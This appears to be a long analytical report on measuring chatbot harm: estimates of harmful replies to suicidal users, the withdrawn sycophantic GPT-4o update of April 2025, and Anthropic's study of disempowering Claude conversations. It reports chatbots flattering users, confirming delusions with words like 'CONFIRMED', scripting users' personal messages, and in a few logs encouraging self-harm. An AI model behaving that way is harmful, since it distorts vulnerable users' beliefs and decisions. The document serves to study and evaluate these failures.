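The yearly totals also hide a reversal. Under the table's assumptions, harmful conversations rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to about 645,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 235,000 in August and 126,000 in December. Someone who compared December 2025 with December 2024 would conclude that total harm had halved. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period, so here it would have missed both the worst month and the recovery.

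### The same harm in the incident databases

Mengesha and colleagues also searched the two main incident databases, which rely mostly on news stories. Using a language model, they found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six concerned individual people, three were reports of safety tests, and three were general stories about many conversations or chatbots. In the OECD's monitor, they found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

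The databases therefore hold a handful of cases a year, compared with an estimate in the millions. The two figures count somewhat different things, because the estimate includes any bad reply, while news stories usually cover only cases involving a death or a lawsuit. Still, the gap shows that a news search reveals little about what chatbots say to people in distress.

The model also estimated how many harmful conversations each entry represented. Its total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two of the general stories. One covered OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Mengesha and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the database totals rise along with their own estimate. The shared rise is weak support for the estimate because part of it comes from press coverage of OpenAI's announcement.

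### How sure is the verdict?

To express their uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave each estimate a factor. A factor of 2 for harm means a 95% chance that the true figure for 2025 lies between 2 million and 8 million. For exposure they used 1.5. They chose these factors by rough judgment, since the method has no formal way to derive them. A computer then draws random values for all four quantities many times and classifies each draw by the signs of two trends:

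exposure trend = ln(E₂ / E₁)

harm-per-exposure trend = ln(H₂ / H₁) − ln(E₂ / E₁)

Here H is harm, E is exposure, and 1 and 2 stand for 2024 and 2025. A trend within 0.05 of zero (about 5%) counts as flat, and any draw with a flat trend is unclassifiable.

With the rounded totals, about 82% of draws are mitigating and 14% are escalating. The method then reduces both shares to account for disagreement between the draws. It subtracts the 14% from the 82%, counts only the remaining 69% or so as classifiable, and divides that between the two verdicts in their original proportions. Exposure rises in practically every draw, so it causes no further reduction. The published result is 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

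Better data would make the conclusion much more certain. For comparison, driverless cars in the United States had 537 reported crashes over an estimated 57 million miles in 2024 and 1,021 over 187 million miles in 2025. The rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, about the same proportional drop as in the chatbot case. But US regulators require companies to report these crashes, so Mengesha and colleagues gave the harm figures a factor of only 1.1, and the probability of "mitigating" was 91%.

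### What happens when one assumption changes

Harm in this estimate is exposure multiplied by the assumed share of undesired replies, so an error in the 0.15% affects harm and exposure equally and cancels out of the rate if the error is the same in both years. The simulation draws the two independently, so it overstates this source of uncertainty. Whether chatbots became safer per conversation depends almost entirely on the assumed fall in the share of undesired replies from 60% to 20% to 8%.

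Those shares come from test conversations that OpenAI selected because they were likely to draw bad replies, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The true shares could easily be much lower. If all of them were a tenth as large, there would be 240,000 and 400,000 harmful conversations instead of 2.4 million and 4 million, but the trend would be the same. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than the totals, as long as the tests exaggerate every model's failures to the same degree.

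Some evidence supports the last part of the fall. OpenAI estimates that undesired replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in actual use as it introduced the October model and other safeguards, close to the assumed drop from 20% to 8%. But the earlier drop, from 60% to 20%, accounts for most of the reduction in the 2025 average. Without the October improvement, that average would have been 38% instead of 33%.

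The 60% is also the least certain of the three. It covers GPT-4o, the default model before GPT-5, as well as earlier models for which OpenAI published no results. Clinicians who compared replies to 630 hard conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o. If the October model fails 8% of the time, GPT-4o would fail about 17% of the time. But the 8% and the 52% come from different tests with different graders, so 17% is not clearly a better estimate than 60%, and OpenAI's published figures are consistent with either.

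Another doubtful assumption is that every chatbot improved as ChatGPT did. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so its figures became a weaker guide to chatbots overall. By May 2026, Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot. Character.AI, whose chatbots play personas and tend to agree with users, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users. It is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the best-known cases.

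| Assumption | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 58.6% | 31.6% | 9.8% |
| Share before August 2025 was 17%, not 60% | 13% | 78% | 8% |
| Only ChatGPT improved, and the rest stayed at 60% | 31% | 57% | 12% |

*The lower two rows apply the published formulas to the reconstructed totals. The last assumes that ChatGPT had 63% of users from August 2025.*

Either change is enough to make "unclassifiable" the most likely verdict, not "escalating". A fair reading of the evidence seems to be that chatbots are probably safer per conversation, judging by one company's figures. Mengesha and colleagues' "medium" confidence in their verdict seems a little too high.

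### What counts as a bad reply, or a relevant conversation

Even with perfect access to the chats, the estimated failure rate would depend on what counts as failure. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbot recommended help in its first reply in 99.7% of conversations, so a test of first replies would give a failure rate of 0.3%. By the tenth refusal, only 27.4% still included a recommendation. If stopping earlier counts as failure, the failure rate is 72.6%.

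The definition of harm can also determine whether chatbots appear to be getting better or worse. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare consecutive versions, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner. An analyst who counted this as harm would conclude that chatbots were getting worse. That may be wrong, because nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, and some that stopped recommending help kept asking whether the user was safe. Clinicians also differ in how they judge replies, and those who graded them for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

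Exposure is hard to estimate for the same reason. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21% were about mental health under a strict definition, which required a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90% under a loose one. The higher figure is unreliable because their classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of unrelated conversations in a validation sample, and errors at that rate could produce nearly all of it. OpenAI's 0.15% is also a strict measure, covering only explicit signs of planning or intent. The monitoring question includes anyone seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so the true exposure is probably larger than the estimate.

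Real chat logs would help, but researchers have few of them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had apparently harmed them. They confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots often acknowledged the person's feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. The worst kind of reply therefore occurs outside tests, but researchers can't estimate how often from 19 people chosen because something had gone wrong.

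A full estimate would also subtract the harm that chatbots prevent. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and turned to AI for comfort or advice. Benefits were common across the group, but people who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported receiving more replies that made harm easier and relying more on the chatbot. A survey like this cannot show whether the chatbots worsened those people's mental health or whether people in more distress used them differently.

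### Newer figures from the companies

OpenAI does not appear to have updated the 0.15%, which Varadarajan and colleagues were still citing in November 2026. Its first report on teenage users came out in October 2026, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, gives the main figures. Teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. The account gives no figure for conversations about self-harm. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites an Anthropic analysis of a million conversations from March and April 2026, in which roughly 6% sought personal guidance. That category is far too broad to replace OpenAI's figure.

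Outsiders also have little way to check how well a company detects these conversations. OpenAI offers to alert parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of self-harm. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no alert arrived. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests might have ended too soon. The testers' organisation, Common Sense Media, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. The alerts may use a different detector from the one behind the 0.15%, so the dispute is only weak evidence about that figure. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing how often its detectors miss conversations they should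 catch.

Better figures would make the answer to this monitoring question more precise, but someone still has to think of asking it. Mengesha and colleagues say that their method will not identify new ways in which AI causes harm. In this case, news stories about suicides drew attention to the problem from 2024 onwards. In late October 2025, when the two years under study were nearly over, OpenAI published the percentage that made an estimate possible.

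## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025: a sign that was seen and overruled

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so heavily. Some of the company's own testers had sensed a problem before the release, but OpenAI went ahead because users in a trial liked the update. Outsiders seldom hear about such warnings, but they know about this one from two accounts OpenAI published and from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

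Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. When one user mockingly asked the updated ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. A chatbot can be kind without being sycophantic. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man whose peers have humiliated him for believing that the Earth is flat. A chatbot can sympathise with him and still tell him that the Earth is round, but it becomes sycophantic if it agrees with him to cheer him up. Such replies can amount to manipulation even if nobody intends it, because approval wins users' trust without giving them any reasons.

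### How the update became flattering

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

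An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has 15% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.645. If it has 30%, the flattering reply wins by 0.69 to 0.68. Two changes that each shifted 15% of the weight towards approval would therefore look harmless in separate tests, but together they would make training start to favour flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

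A few days after the release, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation: the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about a reply when they read it. If the reply encouraged them to open a café, the café may not lose money until months later.

### What the checks showed

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers created many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of ChatGPT users and comparing how they responded. The version that stood out came to be called HH.

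| Check before launch | Result for HH |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for help given to malicious users | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test on a small share of users | Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers said that it felt slightly off |
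| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI had to weigh user data against the impressions of a few employees, and it has said that the users' response decided the outcome. The product team cared especially about this data because how often people returned had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success. The testers had no figures of their own. A sycophancy test could have provided some, and building one was feasible, since Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, had done so in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance but had not yet made that research part of its launch decisions.

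The favourable figures were also weaker evidence than they looked, because flattery can raise them. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,405 people, published in *Science* by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, people were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Users also tend to give high ratings to conversations that could distort their judgment. An A/B test that measures approval can't show whether people came back for better advice or for the praise.

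People seem to want only so much flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money, some of them after consulting a chatbot. Participants found a deliberately more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. They may have wanted information more than support, whereas people who ask about a quarrel may want an ally. OpenAI's own trial is more direct evidence about HH, and users in that trial preferred the flattering version.

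### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. By Sunday the company had agreed that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

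The previous version, GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI went back to GG anyway to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so it can't show that both flatter too much.

Complaints therefore led OpenAI to withdraw HH, which had suddenly become absurdly flattering, but not the milder version that had been in use since late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only about four days, so it probably accounts for few of these cases. GPT-5, which validated users less, became the default in August.

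### Pearl Harbor and hindsight

The testers' remark looks like an obvious warning now, but it may not have looked like one in April 2025. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962), the classic study of this problem, examines why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the United States even though American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes. As History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* summarises the argument, some intelligence pointed to Pearl Harbor, but other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier false alarms had lowered people's guard. After the attack, it was easy to pick out the reports that mattered from this mass of incomplete and conflicting data, which Wohlstetter called "noise".

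The early signs at OpenAI were also ambiguous. The company intended the update to improve ChatGPT's personality, so a tester who said the model felt different was partly describing an expected change. In March, Altman and other leaders had also received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A busy executive could easily have taken these for fan mail, but Altman asked colleagues to look into them.

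It is unclear how specific the testers' warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the channel was separate from the formal testing. "It feels off" belongs at the lowest of Ansoff's five levels of knowledge, while "it flatters people" identifies the threat and suggests how to test for it. But the employees spoke months later, when they knew what had gone wrong, and may have remembered a vague unease as something more definite.

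The comparison with Pearl Harbor only partly excuses OpenAI, because OpenAI could have tested for flattery, whereas analysts in 1941 could not run an experiment to find out where Japan would strike. OpenAI could have given HH and the older model a hundred bad business plans and compared their replies the same afternoon.

### A rule that would have stopped this release

Whether OpenAI should have listened to its testers depends partly on how often their doubts prove unfounded, which the company has not disclosed. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and outsiders know what testers thought of only one. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison welcomed the detail in OpenAI's second account after a thin first statement, and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025). But companies write postmortems about failures, not about updates that a tester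 disliked and that turned out to be fine.

Suppose that one update in ten is too flattering, and that testers say something feels off about 80% of the flattering updates and 30% of the sound ones. If testers could veto any release, then out of 100 updates they would block 8 flattering ones and 27 sound ones, so 23% of their objections would be right. If they objected to only 5% of sound updates, 64% of their objections would be right, and a veto would be much easier to defend.

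The A/B result slightly raises the chance that the update is flattering if flattering updates do well with users more often than sound ones, whereas OpenAI assumed it lowered that chance. Suppose 90% of flattering updates and 60% of sound ones do well. Of the 35 updates that testers dislike, about 7 flattering and 16 sound ones would then do well, so the chance that a disliked update is flattering rises from 23% to 31% if users like it.

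A 31% chance may be too low to justify cancelling an update, but the company has other options. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a paper that revisits Pearl Harbor, treats a warning as a choice between raising the alarm and waiting to learn more. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* makes that choice depend on the prior probabilities, the signals so far and the decision maker's preferences. An AI company can wait cheaply by holding the update for a few days and testing for the specific fault. If the test reliably catches flattery, the delay is worthwhile whenever

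0.31 × cost of a flattering release > cost of the delay.

To justify a delay, a flattering release would have to do only a little over three times as much harm as the delay itself, which seems likely for a product with 500 million weekly users.

It would therefore be sensible to hold an update when testers object and the fault they suspect could itself have produced the good figures, then release it if it passes a test for that fault. With the invented rates, this would delay about a quarter of updates but stop only those that failed the test. It would probably have stopped HH, whose flattery was plain to ordinary users within a day or two. It might not have stopped GG, especially if the test compared each version only with the last, because a model can become more flattering in small steps. Comparing every version with a fixed standard would guard against that. OpenAI could replace the invented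 rates with real ones by recording every objection before launch and checking months later whether it was right.

### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI similarly committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, including personality, even when the only evidence was proxy measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, sometimes let volunteers try updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

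OpenAI later did some of this. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that the system card for GPT-5, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, describes a reward signal meant to reduce sycophancy. For an update in October 2025, OpenAI created new tests for emotional reliance and mental health.

In August 2026 OpenAI again had conflicting test results. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its system card for that month's new ChatGPT models, reports on simulated conversations about self-harm that OpenAI had designed to be difficult. In these, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the company's policies in 9.9% of its messages, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released it, noting that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

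Those trials were more relevant than the one in 2025 because they measured bad replies as well as users' reactions. But conversations about self-harm are rare, and a small trial could miss even a threefold rise. OpenAI does not give the size of the trials, and its promise in 2025 did not specify how bad a test result must be to block a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next major model did better on this test and on those for mental health and emotional reliance.

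### Sycophancy in 2026

The August card has scores for emotional reliance but no section on sycophancy, so outsiders have to look elsewhere for evidence of it. Results depend heavily on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four recent models with older kinds of sycophancy questions, and 22 of the 24 results were zero. A newer test uses posts by people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. On that test, one of the same models, Claude Haiku 4.5, went along with the poster's framing half the time. The sample was only ten posts, but the contrast suggests that a company could run an outdated test and wrongly conclude that its model wasn't sycophantic.

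Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models in longer conversations, in which a simulated user pushes back over five messages. The models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers favoured scenarios that another model had already failed. When they instructed the models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell but the replies became colder. Anthropic reported a similar trade-off in June 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5, which was much less sycophantic than its predecessor but discouraged or moralised slightly more often.

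Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no sign that sycophancy was increasing over time. Their experiment also suggests that sycophancy is not necessarily harmful. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it, yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Even with the more sycophantic chatbot, they ended up no further apart than those without one. This is probably because users still learned something from the advice and partly discounted the flattery. People who are delusional or suicidal may be less able to do that, and the experiment did not test such conversations.

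## Reading 1.5 million conversations for signs of lost judgment

Conversations in which a chatbot encourages a delusion or takes over someone's decisions are rare and private, but the company that runs the chatbot can search its records for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to search about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for signs that Claude could weaken users' judgment. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, belong to outside research groups.

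The study found severe signs of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The sample used to check the classifier was too small for events this rare, so the exact rate is doubtful. The study is more convincing about what these conversations look like and how little users object to them.

### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince them that the land is scrub when endangered species live there. It could get the facts right but pressure them into putting the economy ahead of wildlife, against their values. Or it could draft a public comment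 that misstates their view, which they submit because they are short of time.

A transcript rarely shows what a user values or what they did after the conversation. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measure disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, whether or not they do. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

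The researchers also rate four "amplifying factors", which are not disempowering in themselves but may make disempowerment more likely. Authority projection means treating the AI as a superior. Attachment is an emotional bond with it, reliance is needing it to get through daily life, and vulnerability is being in distress or crisis. The table gives an example of each level, adapted from the researchers' instructions to the classifier.

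| | None | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | User fears a brain tumour; AI says headaches have many causes and suggests a doctor | AI says there is "debate" about whether 5G causes Covid | AI repeatedly tells a forgetful user that these are core ADHD symptoms | AI confirms that a dead mother is sending messages and that the user should take her financial advice |
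| Distorted value judgments | AI asks what matters to the user in a relationship | User asks once if ignoring a date was wrong; AI says yes | User asks again and again if they were selfish in a family quarrel | User asks more than 40 times if they are a good person |
| Distorted actions | AI helps compare three flats | User asks whether to send an email today or tomorrow | User asks what to do at every stage of a job application | User asks what to do about work, relationships, food and when to wake up |
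| Authority projection | User disagrees freely | User defers to the AI on nutrition | User often says the AI knows better | User calls the AI "master" and asks its permission |
| Attachment | User treats it as a tool | User enjoys a regular chat | User says it understands them better than anyone | User doesn't know who they are without it |
| Reliance | AI is one resource among many | User checks it out of habit | User is distressed when it is unavailable | User can't get through the day without it |
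| Vulnerability | User is stable | User is stressed but coping | User's life is badly disrupted | User is in immediate danger |

Under this definition, losing a skill need not be disempowering. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. This person still gets where they want to go, so the loss doesn't affect their judgment or their ability to act on it. Losing the ability to tell reliable claims from unreliable ones would affect their judgment. The distinction seems sound as long as the tool works. But a sailor whose GPS fails at sea might reasonably feel disempowered, and no one could have predicted the problem from chat logs.

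### How the researchers read the logs without reading them

The researchers took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and published their results in January 2026. They used Clio, which Anthropic developed to study conversations without staff reading them.

First, a small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little relevance, such as routine coding help. It also removed those where the user had malicious aims, because the researchers did not think a chatbot should empower such users. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the total.

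A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from none to severe on all seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for evidence that the distortion had happened. For actions, the evidence was usually an expression of regret, and for beliefs it was a sign that the user had accepted a false claim and acted on it.

Next, Opus wrote a short description of what the user and the AI had done in each relevant conversation. Software converted each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and sorted the descriptions into groups. A language model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations. The researchers read these summaries and never saw the conversations in the main sample.

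Clio's privacy protection depends partly on the models leaving out personal details. The prompts from an earlier study, reproduced in Anthropic's appendix to *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), told the model to omit names, places, phone numbers and all other proper nouns. This protection also means that nobody can open a worrying conversation to check whether the model understood it. During development, Sharma and colleagues noticed that the group summaries were not always faithful to the conversations.

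The researchers checked Opus's ratings using conversations that users had shared with Anthropic by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. One person rated 50 of these on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The researchers also tested the screener on 5,000 shared conversations. It wrongly removed about 12% of those that the full classifier rated moderate or severe on any scale.

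### What the conversations contained

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

*Approximate shares of all conversations. The mild and moderate rates come from a chart in Anthropic's summary of the study.*

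Severe vulnerability was much more common, at about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe reliance in 1 in 2,500 and severe authority projection in 1 in 3,900. Disempowerment potential generally increased with the severity of each factor.

The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture. Anthropic's chart shows a slightly higher rate for relationships, about 9.5%. Software development made up around 40% of all conversations and had a rate well under 1%. A chatbot that people used less for coding could have a much higher overall rate than Claude even if it gave identical answers.

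In the severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophancy. Claude typically agreed with something the user already suspected and rarely made up the false claim itself. Some users described a technical glitch or a coincidence as evidence that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". It told others that they were prophets or time travellers. Most of these conversations escalated, with each confirmation becoming the basis for a larger claim.

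Distorted value judgments often involved Claude judging someone who was absent. Users asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude called the partner toxic and told the user to leave. For distorted actions, Claude usually wrote a complete script. Some users asked Claude what to write before nearly every message to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending it. A few came back to say they had instantly regretted sending the message or that it "wasn't me".

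Anthropic stresses that users were not "passively manipulated", since they asked for these answers and rarely pushed back. That describes the conversations fairly, but people can still be misled by answers they asked for. A frightened person who asks whether the neighbours are spying on them and reads "100% certain" becomes more confident with no more reason to be.

Sharma and colleagues also estimate that, at the rates they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. The assumed volume is probably low, since OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. The rates are less certain because they come from one week of a different product.

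### How many of the severe cases are false alarms?

A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. Opus rated 110,233 conversations, so it could have produced all 1,140 flags by wrongly rating about 1% of them as severe. A test on 50 conversations is too small to rule that out. Even if Opus had made no such mistakes in the test, its true error rate could still plausibly be almost 6%, which would produce more than five times as many flags as the study found.

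The screening step helps a great deal here. Without it, a 1% error rate would have produced about 15,000 false flags.

In the test, Opus disagreed with the human on 90 of the 350 ratings, and by two or more levels on 13. We can't apply those error rates to the main sample, because the researchers deliberately filled the test set with conversations that looked severe. The published totals also don't separate ratings that were too high from those that were too low. A moderate conversation rated as severe counts as agreement "within one level", but it would be a false alarm to anyone counting severe cases.

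Moderate cases greatly outnumber severe ones, so overrating even a small share of them can substantially inflate the count of severe cases. Opus rated 7,200 conversations as moderate or severe for distorted beliefs. Suppose it classed 10% of the truly moderate ones as severe and 25% of the truly severe ones as moderate.

| True level | Conversations | Rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 640 | 480 |
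| Moderate | 6,560 | 656 |
| Total | 7,200 | 1,136 |

*The error rates are invented. The true numbers are chosen to match the study's totals.*

These assumptions would reproduce the published figure almost exactly, but only 42% of the severe ratings would be right, and the true rate would be 0.043%. In the other 58%, Claude would still have endorsed questionable beliefs, so they would not be entirely false alarms. If Opus tended to underrate conversations instead, the true rate would be higher than 0.076%. The screener's misses also push the true rate up, though probably by no more than about 13%.

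The group summaries show that some flags were plainly wrong. In the second most common type of conversation flagged for authority projection, the user was the superior and had Claude call them "master". In one group flagged for distorted actions, people requested complete news articles for social media and asked for text that would evade AI detectors. Those articles may harm readers, but it is hard to see how requesting them harms the user's judgment.

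The figures for actual distortion were checked even less. The researchers adjusted the instructions until the model gave the right answer on "a handful" of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious mistakes when they searched for those examples. This argument is reasonable but informal, and it is stronger for beliefs than for actions. About 720 of the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs had evidence of it, so the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 10% to produce them all by mistake. A rate of about 2% would be enough to produce all the cases for actions, which were about 270 out of 13,172.

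Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. The method does miss such people, but false alarms could offset some or all of the missing cases. The published range for distorted beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts for random sampling error but not for mistakes by the classifier, so we can't use it to tell whether the figures are too low.

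A better test would take fairly little work. If several people read 200 of the shared conversations that Opus had rated severe, they could estimate the share of correct ratings to within about seven percentage points. Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional conversations already had three people label 100 conversations after a practice round, and Claude agreed with them 84% to 94% of the time on simpler questions. Using several readers would also show how often people agree about what counts as severe.

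### One conversation at a time

The classifier rated each conversation separately. Someone who asks Claude one small question about their marriage every evening for a year would produce 365 conversations with mild potential or none. Gradual loss of judgment might look like that, so the study could miss the harm that most needs early detection. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its safeguards, which mostly work on individual exchanges.

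The design also does not show how many people are affected. Suppose everyone has ten conversations a week, and 0.08% of all conversations show severe attachment. Then 0.8% of users are affected if each has only one such conversation, but only 0.08% are if all ten of their conversations show it. The second pattern may be closer to the truth, because a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that even among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, only a small group used it in a highly emotional way.

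Following users over time is possible but difficult. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) follows users in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, by linking conversations from the same scrambled internet address. Several people can share an address, so the researchers discarded 677,000 conversations that seemed to come from shared networks, and they still advise caution about results for individual users. Anthropic could link conversations much more accurately by account, but this would intrude further on users' privacy.

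### Why people approve

Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of rated conversations. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this was true of all three kinds. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every topic, so it isn't simply because users prefer conversations about, say, relationships to those about code.

Timing could explain part of the higher approval rate for conversations flagged for disempowerment potential, however. The approval rate for all conversations rose from about 76% in October 2024 to 84% in November 2025, and flagged conversations also became more common over that period. A conversation from late 2025 was therefore more likely both to be flagged and to get a thumbs-up, even if users didn't prefer flagged conversations. If every flagged conversation had come from June 2025 or later, timing alone would put their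 approval rate about three percentage points above the overall average. Comparing conversations from the same month would remove this effect.

Users gave below-average ratings when they appeared to have acted against their own values. This suggests that people like such advice until they see the results, but the finding is partly circular because expressing regret was one of the signs used to identify these conversations. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. They presumably didn't know the beliefs were false, so ratings are unlikely to reveal this harm.

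A company that trained its chatbot directly on such ratings might make the problem worse, much as OpenAI did with flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's own training had this flaw. They examined a preference model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them and helps steer training. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and selected the highest-scoring one. Selecting from more replies barely changed how often the selected reply was disempowering, so the preference model neither rewarded nor discouraged disempowerment overall.

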